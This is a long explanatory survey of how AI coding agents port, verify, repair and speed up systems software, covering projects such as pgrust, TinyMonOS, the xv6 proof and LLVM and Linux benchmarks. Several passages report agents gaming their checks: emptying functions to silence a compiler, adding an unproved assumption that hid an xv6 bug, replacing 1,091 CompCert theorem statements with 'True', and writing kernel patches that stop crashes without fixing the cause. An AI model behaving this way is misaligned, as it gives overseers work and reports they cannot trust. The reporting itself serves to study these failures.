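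Some programmers would still rather have Bun in Zig. The maintainers of Buz, a fork of Bun's last Zig version, warn against using it in production because it has known vulnerabilities and does not yet pass all the tests. They currently accept only contributions made with a language model's help, so they aren't rejecting AI.

### Four attempts at Postgres

Michael Malis and Jason Seibel are building pgrust, a Rust version of Postgres that they want agents to be able to change more safely than the C original. *Postgres in Rust* (Malis, 2026) reports that success took four attempts and about $100,000.

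In the first attempt, Codex agents rebuilt Postgres one feature at a time, using a structure similar but not identical to the original. Within about four weeks the new database passed 96 per cent of Postgres's regression tests, but then progress almost stopped. The main problem was the planner, which decides how to carry out a query. To find the names of all users over 30, Postgres creates one plan step that reads the table, filters the rows and selects the names. The agents' version used three steps, one for each job. Both plans give the right answer, but much of the remaining code had to match the single step, and Postgres's tests compare printed plans as well as results. Malis found dozens of such differences and abandoned that version.

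For the second attempt, Seibel used c2rust, an ordinary program that converts C into Rust by fixed rules. After two days of adjustments, it produced 5.3 million lines that passed every regression test and ran about as fast as Postgres. But nearly all of the code was unsafe, and it still read like C. Making one function safe meant also changing the functions that called it and the ones it called, and there could be hundreds of these.

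In the third attempt, Malis started a new codebase and had agents rewrite the converted code crate by crate. Circular dependencies caused trouble, as they had in Bun. The agents got around them by leaving a connection open at each end and joining the two ends later. About 10,000 of these connections did not fit, because agents had described the same thing in different ways. For example, Postgres has a type called Relation that refers to a table's data. Some agents translated it as a reference to the data and others as a plain number. Each crate compiled and looked reasonable on its own. Malis had spent about $50,000, and even Fable could not repair the codebase.

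On the fourth attempt, agents had to connect the parts as early as possible, and other agents checked for mismatches throughout. Fable wrote about the first 50,000 lines before Anthropic withdrew it under US export controls, according to Orosz, and the older Opus wrote the rest. The finished version has 1.8 million lines and passes the whole regression suite. Connecting the parts early made separate agents settle on the same translation before they had written too much, which is some of what the porting guide and lifetime table had done for Bun.

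On the main check of more than 46,000 queries, pgrust's output matches what Postgres expects, according to the project page. As of June, pgrust could also start from an existing Postgres data folder and passed the isolation tests, which check that simultaneous transactions do not interfere with one another. *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* described it as neither ready for production nor tuned for speed, and existing Postgres extensions did not work with it.

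Testing pgrust has also turned up bugs in Postgres. Luu, who knows Malis, lists several that Malis has reported. One could make a valid operation on a type of index fail, another returned wrong results from queries on JSON data, and a third let amounts of money overflow. Several others were memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries for text search. A faithful translation should copy the original's mistakes, so comparing the two databases' results on the same queries would not reveal all of them. New tests could reveal the rest, as could Rust's checks, which stop the program in places where C would carry on. These reports are good evidence that Malis tests beyond the supplied suite, and Postgres benefits from them even if nobody adopts pgrust. They don't establish how well pgrust would handle years of customers' data.

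### A smaller port under closer control

Andreas Kling took a more cautious approach with Ladybird, the independent browser he founded, which critics had compared with FastRender. In February 2026, he used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. That part reads a script and turns it into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling says he chose what to translate next and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines.

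Kling required the two versions to generate identical bytecode and found no regressions. This check is stricter than most test suites because any script on the web can serve as a new test. Kling could use it because he was replacing a single component with clear inputs and outputs, and the old one still worked. Bun's developers had no such exact comparison for behavior like the timing of network connections.

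### What a port proves

Agents translating a program can avoid most of the decisions its makers faced. Sumner and his colleagues had already worked out Bun's features, architecture and data structures, and the Zig source showed what almost every line had to do. This objection is stronger for pgrust, because a converter with no language model also passed every Postgres test. A perfect score is therefore little evidence of what the agents contributed. Their code is safer and people can read and change it, but the regression suite does not measure those qualities.

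Malis's failures support Dix's complaint, which Willison quotes, that critics of the Bun port are "selling this entire thing short". All four attempts had Postgres and its tests available, yet the first three ended in code that agents could not turn into a safe, complete database, so having an existing program to copy clearly does not make the job simple. Each time, Malis worked out why the attempt had failed and changed the method. Sumner played the same role when agents emptied out functions to silence the compiler. These projects are strong evidence for Dix's claim about what agents can do with "proper direction", but that direction came from people who knew the systems intimately. Orosz lists such an engineer and a very robust test suite among the conditions for repeating Bun's success.

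Ports are weaker evidence of what agents can do on software in general. An agent translating Bun can read or run the old code when it doesn't know what should happen in some odd case, but an agent building a new database has no old version to check. Mitchell Hashimoto, who calls $165,000 an "incredible deal" for the port, also says that Fable is at its best on focused tasks with clear reward functions. A port's reward function is about as clear as one can be.

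Eini's warning that rewrites lose years of accumulated fixes applies less to these projects than to vinext. A fix is usually a few lines of source, so agents that translate every line will carry most fixes over, along with the bugs. Agents that rebuild a program from its outward behaviour don't have those lines to follow.

A copied design can also become the basis for something new. Bun itself began in 2021, when Sumner translated part of a Go program called esbuild by hand, line by line. Malis plans something similar for pgrust. He reports that an unpublished fifth version is faster than Postgres on ordinary transactions and matches ClickHouse, a database built for analysis, on queries where ClickHouse is hundreds of times faster than Postgres. If other people confirm his results, agents will have helped to change how a major database works inside, although ClickHouse's developers had already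 shown that such speeds were possible.

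## Why agents go only as far as their tests

Malis could run Postgres to see what pgrust should do, and Bun's developers had years of tests. Agents on other projects depend on checks that people supply or the agents write themselves. An agent keeps working until its check passes, so it removes the faults the check can detect and tends to leave the rest, such as the gaps in the C compiler's handling of system headers.

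If an agent's first draft contains 100 faults and its tests can detect 60 of them, the other 40 will probably remain however long the agent works. A better model might make only 50 faults, and the same tests would miss 20 of them. With the original model, tests that detected 90 per cent of faults would leave 10. Either a better model or better tests would therefore leave fewer faults in the program.

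Systems programmers rely on four main kinds of oracle, each with its own blind spots.

| Oracle | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output | The program's output with an answer someone wrote down | Cases the author didn't think of, and wrong answers the author wrote down |
| Reference program | The outputs of two programs given the same input | Faults that both programs share |
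| Fixed point | A compiler with the copy it makes of itself | Faults in features the compiler doesn't use, and faults that copy themselves |
| Formal proof | Every possible run with a mathematical statement | Anything the statement omits, and errors in the proof's assumptions |

### TinyMonOS

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system for PCs. One agent wrote every line of it, including the tools that build it. Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, ran Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and published the complete transcript. Half of the 28 prompts were nudges of three words or fewer, such as "proceed". The agent made nearly all the technical decisions and wrote its own tests.

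The operating system has a file system, a command shell and two simple programming languages. The agent finished it 35 minutes after Monperrus approved the plan. It then took 6.2 hours of activity to write an assembler, a C compiler and a linker that could replace the existing tools.

TinyMonOS leaves out much of what makes kernels hard to write. It runs one task at a time with interrupts off, so it doesn't show how agents handle timing errors between tasks, which are among the worst faults in real kernels. It also lacks paging, which gives each program its own view of memory, and user mode, which keeps programs from interfering with the kernel. A file can hold at most 4 kilobytes. The C compiler runs on Linux because TinyMonOS cannot load native programs.

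The compiler is written in C, so another compiler, GCC, had to translate it first. The result was stage 1. Stage 1 compiled the same source code to make stage 2, and stage 2 compiled it again to make stage 3. The first two stages contain different machine code, because GCC and the agent's compiler translate C differently. But they come from the same source, so if both work, they should translate any program identically. Stages 2 and 3 should therefore match byte for byte, and they did for all three tools.

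This test needs no expected answers, and it is demanding because the tools' source runs to thousands of lines. But passing it did not show that the compiler was correct. The next day the agent wrote a game that chose a monster's move by dividing a random number by the number of moves and taking the remainder. The compiler treated large positive numbers as negative in such divisions. With four moves, 4,294,967,295 should give a remainder of 3, but the compiler treated the same bits as −1, which gives a remainder of −1. The game then read outside its list of moves and got a garbled name and an absurd amount of damage. The tools had been able to reproduce themselves perfectly, presumably because their own source never divided such a number.

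A fault can also survive by copying itself. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly inserts a back door into every new version of itself. Comparing the compiler's later stages would not reveal the back door, because they would all match.

The agent ran its four scripted tests 125 times. It used 16 small C programs for quick checks, and a slower test that booted the whole machine, typed commands and compared the output with the expected text. Twenty-three runs failed, 14 of them while the agent was switching from the old tools to its own. Another 10 hung, crashed or ended without a pass or fail result.

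Other agents then searched the transcript for every fault that had been discovered, and a script checked their quotations. The agents found 113 faults in the system, 91 of them in the assembler, compiler, linker and C library. Forty-five produced no error message. For example, the compiler misread the code for the backspace key as the letter b, so typing a b in the shell acted as a backspace, and "build" appeared as "uild". Nothing crashed, and the agent noticed only because its test compared the text on the screen with the text it expected.

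Monperrus concludes that an agent is as good as its oracles, but the fault counts support a slightly weaker claim. The scripted tests were the first to reveal only 25 of the faults, including those in the tests themselves. The agent found 34 by reading its own code, although it was usually reading that code because of a nearby failure. The total also leaves out any faults that neither the tests nor the reading exposed, and nobody has run independent tests on TinyMonOS to estimate how many there are.

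### A bug that cancelled itself out

One fault in the assembler went unnoticed because programs used the same wrong formula to write data and to read it back. To find an item in a list of four-byte numbers, a program multiplies the item's position by 4 and counts that many bytes from the start. The assembler left the 4 out of the multiplication instruction, so programs calculated the wrong location.

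Suppose, for simplicity, that the result was always twice what it should have been. A program that stores the number 7 as item 3 should put it 12 bytes from the start, but puts it at byte 24 instead. When the program reads item 3 back, it makes the same mistake and finds the 7 at byte 24. The agent's test stored and read back data in this way, and it passed.

The fault became apparent when a different program, Linux, wrote the list. Linux gives every program it starts a list of the words on the command line, and one of the agent's tools needed item 1, the name of its input file. In the simplified version, Linux had put item 1 at byte 4, but the tool read from byte 8, so it could not open the file. The agent corrected the assembler but never strengthened the test, which would still pass if the fault came back.

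Twelve further defects were in the tests and the scripts around them. One test had no expected result, so the script skipped it. Some commands printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed, which misled the agent until it noticed an error line directly above a success line. Other checks failed on a working machine. For example, one script waited for a start-up message that the emulator had discarded before the script connected. False alarms waste time, but a false pass is worse because it can hide any number of faults in the program.

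### What agents do when told to test

Dan Luu measured how well agents test their own work by grading it with tests they had not seen. For *agentic testing* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol implement the zstd compression format in Rust about 4,800 times, in 30 groups of 160 runs. He gave one group no advice about testing and told each of the other groups to use a particular tool or technique, such as writing tests before code, trying random inputs or proving properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

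The group without advice did better than most. Agents in the other groups mostly wrote their usual tests and used the technique they were advised to use only superficially. Those with proof tools proved facts that hardly mattered. One proof assumed that three numbers lay within a range and then concluded the same thing. The agents told to compare two implementations never wrote two complete ones, and when they wrote a part twice, they made the same mistake in both versions. Those told to write tests first wrote twice as many tests but did worse.

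Some tests passed even though they ran faulty code. Zstd reads certain data in the reverse of the order in which it was written, and agents often got this wrong. Several then tested the code on data that is the same in both directions, which hid the error. One agent had even identified the order as a risk and audited the code for it.

Another common mistake involved a count that zstd calculates from two bytes, as byte 1 + 256 × byte 2 + 32,512. Many agents replaced the last addition with a bitwise OR, which combines the bits of two numbers without carrying. If byte 1 is 5 and byte 2 is 0, both versions give 32,517. If byte 1 is 0 and byte 2 is 1, the right answer is 32,768, but the OR gives 32,512. The wrong version therefore passes any test of this calculation in which byte 2 is 0. Agents in one group used a solver to prove properties of this calculation and still wrote the wrong version.

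A few lines of advice that Luu wrote himself scored highest. They told agents to look for inputs where a likely mistake would change the result. The differences between groups were small, though, and he warns against taking the ranking seriously.

Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It passed every zstd test more than 99 per cent of the time, whatever advice it was given, and each run cost about $1. Luu had to find harder tasks, so he chose IMAP, a protocol for reading mail on a server, and Pandoc, a program that converts documents between many formats. GPT-5.6 Sol could not implement IMAP effectively.

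Astra succeeded on zstd without being given better tests, which counts against a strict version of the claim that agents go only as far as their tests. A good enough model makes fewer mistakes to begin with. But zstd has a public specification and existing implementations that Astra may have learned from, and Luu needed a reliable hidden test suite to know that it had succeeded.

People also respond to better models by giving them larger jobs. If a new model makes half as many mistakes per thousand lines and people use it for programs ten times as long, each program has five times as many mistakes to find. This may explain Luu's observation that models' ability to build is growing faster than their ability to check. The gap could narrow if laboratories trained models to test well, which Luu suspects they could do, much as they have trained them to make code faster.

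### Specifications for agents

Luu's agents had a specification for zstd, but kernel developers often lack a complete one, because much of what a change must preserve is scattered through code and comments. In *OSFOUNDRY*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents collect this information in one document. The first part is a plan that states the goal, what must stay the same, which files the agents may change and how to tell when they have finished. The second part lists, for each module of the system, what must be true before and after each operation, what the module requires from other modules and guarantees to them, and how it uses locks to keep simultaneous tasks from interfering.

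One agent writes the document by studying the code and questioning the developer. A second writes and tests the program, a third reviews it, and a fourth revises the document when the reviewer finds a gap in it. The document is in structured English, so no program can prove that the code matches it.

The team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried this on xv6, a small Unix-like system used for teaching. An agent turned xv6's code into about 8,000 lines of specification covering 259 modules, and a developer settled the unclear points. Another agent used the specification to write SpecOS, a new system of 13,000 lines of C, which booted and passed all 70 of xv6's functional tests. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, rated all 259 modules equivalent to the originals when either of two strong models wrote them, and 90.3 per cent when a smaller model did. Agents given ordinary descriptions did worse, even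 when they could also read the source code of each module's dependencies.

The specification came from xv6's code, so SpecOS is closer to a translation of xv6 by way of English than to a new design. The agents also added a graphical interface and three optimisations. One of these delays copying a program's memory until the program or its copy changes something, which made a suitable workload up to 4.41 times as fast. But the developers had asked for each optimisation by name, and all three were already well known.

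The optimisations also show why a specification may have to include some of the code's design as well as its behaviour. An operation that must "return a free page of memory" can take it from one shared list, but then the processors have to wait for one another. To get a faster version, Zhang and colleagues specified that each processor needs its own list.

The team also used the method on 11 recent bug fixes in Linux. With both systems using GPT-5.5, OSFoundry completed nine and Codex completed five. OSFoundry succeeded wherever Codex did, so their results differed on four tasks. If the two were equally good, all four would favour OSFoundry by chance one time in 16. A language model judged the patches that had no specific test. OSFoundry also had a separate reviewer and a library of kernel knowledge, so the specification may not explain the whole difference.

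Both of OSFoundry's failures began in the specification. One involved the attributes that the NTFS file system stores for each file. An attribute's name had to start immediately after a header, but the agents' specification required only that it start somewhere inside the record. The code met that weaker requirement, so it could read a name from the wrong place.

### Proofs written by agents

Passing xv6's tests is a modest standard, because the tests evidently missed bugs in xv6 itself. Frans Kaashoek, who co-wrote xv6, and Zeldovich found 11 of these bugs by having agents prove the system correct (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

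Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Whoever writes the proof states each step in a formal language, such as Rocq or Lean, and a program checks it. This used to take years of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 3 person-years for CompCert, a verified C compiler, and about 20 for the seL4 kernel. In February 2026, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) described an agent proving a single step of a compiler correct. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that an ordinary coding agent did better at such proofs than systems built specially for them.

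The xv6 proof took 102 days, including the time to build the method behind it. Claude Code agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq for a kernel of 6,657 lines, or about 190 lines per kernel line. The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If someone types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds with eight processor cores running at once, even if the power fails at any moment.

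One of the bugs had survived because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator. By default, the emulator records which pages of memory a program has used. A processor that follows the RISC-V specification does this only after the kernel switches the feature on, and xv6 never switched it on. On such a processor, the kernel would have received requests it could not handle. The proof exposed the bug because it used the official model of the processor, and it also exposed a bug in that model.

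The agents sometimes evaded the task. One could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug, so it altered xv6 and added an unproved assumption that hid the bug. Late in the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked whether everything was finished. An agent replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was empty, because it assumed that every reboot began with a fresh disk. Rocq had accepted the proof, which was valid but did not show that a user's files would survive. An agent had noted the problem earlier, in a long document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full.

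*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. Agents translated CompCert, a compiler, and its proofs from Rocq into Lean in about six weeks. CompCert's main theorem guarantees that a compiled program does only what its source code allows. In the first review, other agents compared the translation with the original and found that the translating agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with the word "True". The code had still built without errors because "True" is always provable. The finished version proves all 4,908 items on the project's list.

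Even a correct and useful theorem covers only part of a program. Ten agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing less than a gigabyte of data returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for two functions that returned their input unchanged, or two that used the same wrong format. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports tests of lean-zip with 105 million generated inputs, which found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads archive headers. The tests also found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

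The xv6 theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to run xv6 to check that it printed output. The theorem also does not rule out one program obtaining another's secret data.

### Whether better oracles remove the limit

People gave the agents much more technical guidance on the xv6 file system proof than on the CompCert translation. The expert who directed the CompCert work sent the agents 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper and had to supply many of the abstractions. The agents had described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks, which made the statements too long and fragile to work with. The agents finished the proofs only after the two researchers made them describe files and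 directories directly. The models and systems also differed, but the most likely explanation is that CompCert already had its definitions and theorems, while the xv6 proof needed new ones.

Better oracles can therefore remove much of the limit when the right behaviour is already precisely specified. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) uses an existing program as the specification. Agents look for a faster version and prove it equivalent to the original, so they can replace whole algorithms without anyone writing a new specification. Similarly, Wang and colleagues kept CompCert's main theorem fixed while GPT-6 Astra changed the compiler for 24 hours. Programs compiled with the changed version ran in 11.7 per cent less time than those compiled with the original.

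Without such an account, much of the human work becomes writing one. Excluding the processor model, the main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, about 70 per cent of the length of the kernel. Someone has to understand these definitions to know what the proof establishes. About 3,000 of the lines describe memory and devices, and other kernels for the same machine could reuse them. The definitions can also stay much the same when the code changes. Each time the researchers changed xv6, an agent repaired the proofs within hours.

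Agents can write specifications too. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a project in which an agent wrote the programming language's definition, the theorems and the proofs, and the supervisor did not examine the verified code. Leaving the code unexamined is reasonable if the definitions describe the language people wanted. The agents that found the 1,091 empty theorems had an original to compare them with, which a new system lacks. If an agent misunderstands what its user wants, its specification, program and proof can all agree with one another and pass every check. To find the mistake, somebody who knows what the system is for must read the specification or use the program.

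## Repairing, speeding up and maintaining large existing systems

An agent trying to speed up a driver, the part of a kernel that controls one device, will probably delete a line that reads a value from a network card and never uses it. That line may be necessary, because on many machines a command from the kernel can wait in the hardware on its way to the card, and reading from the card forces the command through. For example, a driver may tell the card to stop, do the read, and then give the memory the card was using back to the kernel. Without the read, the card may still be running when another program receives that memory, and the next packet to arrive will overwrite that program's data.

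Most emulators deliver such commands immediately, so tests on an emulator would still pass. On real hardware, the fault would appear in whichever program got the memory, and nothing there would point to the driver. Whoever wrote the line knew this but may not have left a comment. An agent translating the driver could copy the line without understanding it, as Bun's agents could with most of the Zig code. An agent changing the driver has to know why the line is there. If it gets the reason wrong, the maintainers could spend years looking for the fault.

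### Repairing LLVM

*LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 423 jobs that LLVM's developers had already done. The team started with about 70,000 changes to four recent versions and kept the 1,222 that resolved a reported issue and came with a test. Of these, they kept the 492 where the test failed before the developers' change and LLVM's whole test suite passed after it. Finally, they removed jobs whose reports were unclear or gave away the solution. Three quarters of the remaining jobs are bug fixes, and most of the others are optimisations.

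The median change by the developers touched only 52 lines in two files and was finished six days after somebody reported the issue. But an agent has to find those lines among roughly 50 million. That is more than fifty times the size of the largest project in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of issues from Python software. The best systems now resolve nearly 95 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset.

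On LLVM, the best of twelve combinations of model and harness resolved 46 issues (10.9 per cent), and the worst resolved 11. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1. None came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and an average attempt cost only 19 cents, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of the strongest agents of late 2026. But the makers of these four models report that they resolve roughly 70 to 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, so weak models can't explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks.

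Most attempts failed before any test could run. On average, only 37 per cent of the agents' patches fitted the code they were meant to change, 22 per cent produced a compiler that built, and 6 per cent resolved the issue. A patch lists the lines to remove and add, along with a few surrounding lines, and it does not fit if the removed or surrounding lines differ from the file. Tian and colleagues suspect that the agents poorly understood LLVM's structure. But an agent that edits the files directly and lets Git write the patch should almost never produce one that does not fit. The agents were limited to 50 steps per attempt, and many may have run out before finishing.

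Another of the team's experiments is better evidence that LLVM's structure matters. The team gave models without a harness the files that the developers had changed, and the best result was 4 per cent. Knowing which files to change was not enough, presumably because the code also had to satisfy rules set elsewhere in the compiler. This experiment also overstates the difficulty for an agent, because the models could not compile their work.

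The twelve combinations often succeeded on different issues, and together they resolved 153. The team wrote a program that discarded patches that did not fit or build, removed duplicates, and had a model choose among the rest. The program selected a correct patch for 93 of the 153 issues, but missed the correct patches that agents had written for the other 60.

### Stopping a kernel crash

Google's syzbot service runs the Linux kernel on generated input around the clock and reports crashes to the kernel's developers. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 534 of these bugs. Each agent received the crash report, a small program that triggered the crash, and a tool that built the modified kernel and ran the program again. Each use of the tool took about 20 minutes.

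With a budget of $5.60 per bug, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74 per cent of the crashes. Another model judged that only 20 per cent of Claude's patches had the same logic as the developers' fix. Bugs often have more than one good fix, so the true success rate lies between those two figures.

The gap is so wide because an agent can stop a crash without fixing its cause. Suppose the kernel frees a network connection too early, and a later function crashes when it uses that connection. A patch could make the function return whenever the connection looks invalid. The program that triggered the crash would then finish, but the kernel would still free the connection too early, and another function might use it next. Huang and colleagues found many patches of this sort. Other patches replaced a bad value with a valid one, which hid the error from the caller.

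The tool made this problem worse. Gemini 3 Pro stopped 58 per cent of the crashes without it and 75 per cent with it, but the share of patches that matched the developers' fix stayed at about 15 per cent. If the additional successes had matched as often as the earlier ones, that share would have risen to about 19 per cent. When given the names of the right files, the model stopped fewer crashes but matched slightly more of the developers' fixes.

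Even the test of whether a patch stopped a crash can give the wrong result, because many kernel crashes depend on timing. The team ran the triggering program 25 times on every patched kernel. A crash that still happened in one run out of ten would go undetected about 7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁵).

Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and the agents that completed nine of eleven Linux fixes for OSFoundry used the newer GPT-5.5. Eleven fixes are too few to show how much the problem has shrunk. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how kernel developers handle bugs, concludes that nearly everything after a bug is found is still mostly manual work. A maintainer has to find the cause, judge whether an attacker could use it, write the patch, take it through review on a mailing list, and adapt it for older versions that people still run.

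### Making old code faster

Speed seems a better goal for agents, since they can measure it. *GSO*, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues, collects 102 cases in which an expert made a well-known program or library faster. The agent receives the older code and a performance test, and must match the expert's speed without changing the results. In 2025 the best model did so in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. By December of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 25 per cent, according to the benchmark's own update (GSO, 2025).

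Many of the early failures came from agents changing the wrong level of the program. NumPy, a Python library for calculations, does its intensive calculations in compiled code. When OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to speed up a NumPy operation, it wrote a Python replacement that covered a few simple cases, whereas the expert had rewritten the compiled code. The same model succeeded on 21 per cent of the tasks in Python but only 4 per cent of those involving C or C++. It also added compiler options to a project that already used optimised builds.

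The model also found a real improvement in the image library Pillow, which counted the pages of a TIFF file by loading them one at a time, so the work grew with the square of the number of pages. Each page's header gives the position of the next, so the model made the library jump from header to header without decoding the images. Counting then took less than a quarter of the time.

A larger benchmark, *SWE-fficiency* (2025), has 498 tasks and gives partial credit. The score is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's, as *PerfAgent* (2026) explains. For example, if an expert cuts a 10-second job to 2 seconds and an agent cuts it to 4, their speed-ups are 5 and 2.5, so the agent scores 0.5. The first agents averaged less than 0.23.

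That average can be misleading, because it is a harmonic mean, which averages reciprocals and so lets a few very low scores dominate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that the ten worst tasks out of 498 accounted for between 59 and 83 per cent of the weight in an agent's score. An agent that equals the expert on nine tasks and scores 0.01 on a tenth gets a harmonic mean of only 0.09.

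Chen and colleagues also ran the experts' own changes on four types of cloud machine, three times each. Many did not hold up.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's change was faster in every run | Expert's change still met the benchmark's own rule | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

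The typical expert change in SWE-Perf, a third benchmark, barely changed the running time, so an agent's score is mostly noise. The other two benchmarks have 450 dependable tasks in total. Chen and colleagues looked at ten sets of published results and found that at least one agent had equalled or beaten the expert on 384 of those tasks, or 85 per cent. At least one had made the program faster on 449.

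However, taking the best of ten attempts is a generous measure. Ten agents that each succeeded on 17 per cent of the tasks, independently of one another, would together also cover about 85 per cent. A user with only one agent could do far worse than the headline figure. If users can run ten attempts and have a dependable timing test, they can pick the fastest correct one, which is much easier than picking the right repair for LLVM.

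On such tasks, agents now have more trouble making code faster than keeping it correct. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), up to 94 per cent of an agent's patches were correct, but their speed gains fell well short of what the developers had achieved. *SWE-Opt* attributes this gap to weak reasoning about performance. That fits the NumPy case, where the model worked on the wrong part of the code.

Newer models help people with this kind of work. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked people to speed up a script that trains a model and randomly assigned them to use Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get the script to the speed that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. A script is far smaller than a database, and speeding it up doesn't risk breaking other people's programs.

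Agents can get larger gains by replacing old code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight scientific projects in which agents' work ranged from updating a build process to rewriting a program for graphics processors, with speed-ups of more than 60 times. The rest of the title cautions that agents cannot judge whether the science is right. A rewrite that changes a rounding rule may run faster but produce wrong results, and only a scientist who knows the field might notice.

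### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is about work its own researchers needed done, whereas benchmarks use jobs that somebody has already finished. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

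From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Serving code is systems software that has to share scarce processors among many requests, respond quickly, and fit in with code that other engineers are changing at the same time. An agent monitoring a training run mostly reads measurements and reports what it finds. The tasks may also have differed in length, so the kind of work might not explain the whole gap.

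OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October. If they learned to hand over more suitable ones, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgement.

A success rate of 25 per cent can still save time if checking the result is quick enough. Suppose a task takes an engineer four hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the engineer starts from scratch after a failure. At 25 per cent, the average is 0.5 + 0.75 × 4, or 3.5 hours, which saves half an hour. At 79 per cent, the average is about 1.3 hours. If checking the serving code takes more than an hour, the engineer would finish sooner on average by writing it alone, unless the failed attempt contains something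 useful.

In that example, the person who saves time also does the checking, but in an open-source project, a contributor can save four hours and leave the half-hour of checking to a maintainer.

### What maintainers accept, and whether it works

In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed agent patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for maintainers' disagreements over human-written patches. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the review. Still, the study shows that the benchmark score of "nearly 95 per cent" overstates how many patches a project could use.

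In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes on GitHub in which an agent claimed to make a program faster. Maintainers merged 57 per cent of those on which they had reached a decision, and gave no reason for 61 per cent of the rejections.

Little about the change itself predicted whether maintainers would accept it. Adding tests or measurements made no detectable difference, though accepted changes deleted more code, relative to what they added, than rejected ones did. Maintainers accepted 31 to 37 per cent of an agent's changes when it had little record of success in the project, and 70 per cent when it had a good one.

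The team then ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three delivered less, and nine made no clear difference or slowed the program. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Some of those differences may be harmless, but the deleted read in the network driver would be this kind of change. The team had chosen merged changes that altered a test, so the agents' other changes could be better or worse.

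Rejected changes seem to have been worse. The claimed improvement held up in six of the 23 that the team managed to run. Maintainers may be better than chance at choosing, although the team selected and tested the two groups differently. In one merged change, an agent cut the time to list free appointments in the calendar program Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds, by its own measurement. Two maintainers looked at the change, and one merged it 69 minutes after the agent submitted it. Neither reported repeating the measurement.

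It is harder to say how well agent-written code holds up over time. Qi and colleagues cite research on 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. They also cite an earlier finding that maintainers merged most changes from Claude Code, but that people revised nearly half of those before the merge. Neither study follows a large system for years. A good study would compare changes by agents and by people in the same parts of the same system, and count how often somebody later had to repair or remove them. It would need to account for difficulty, because maintainers may give agents the easier jobs.

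### What projects allow

Large projects have adopted very different rules on AI contributions. Zig, the language Bun's developers left, bans the use of language models in code contributions, bug reports and comments. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation has defended the ban by describing reviewing a newcomer's first patch as an investment in the newcomer. A reviewer who explains a mistake hopes to gain a colleague who won't repeat it, and that doesn't happen if a model wrote the patch. This argument would apply even if agents wrote excellent code.

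The Linux kernel's rules, written down early in 2026, allow AI tools. Every patch carries a line in which someone certifies that they have the right to submit it, and an agent may not add that line. The person who adds it must review the code and take responsibility for it, and should name the tool in a separate line.

LLVM's January 2026 policy also requires a person to read and understand everything before asking for a review. It forbids agents that act in the project's forums or repositories without human approval, and it bars the use of AI on simple issues set aside for beginners. Its stated principle is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review.

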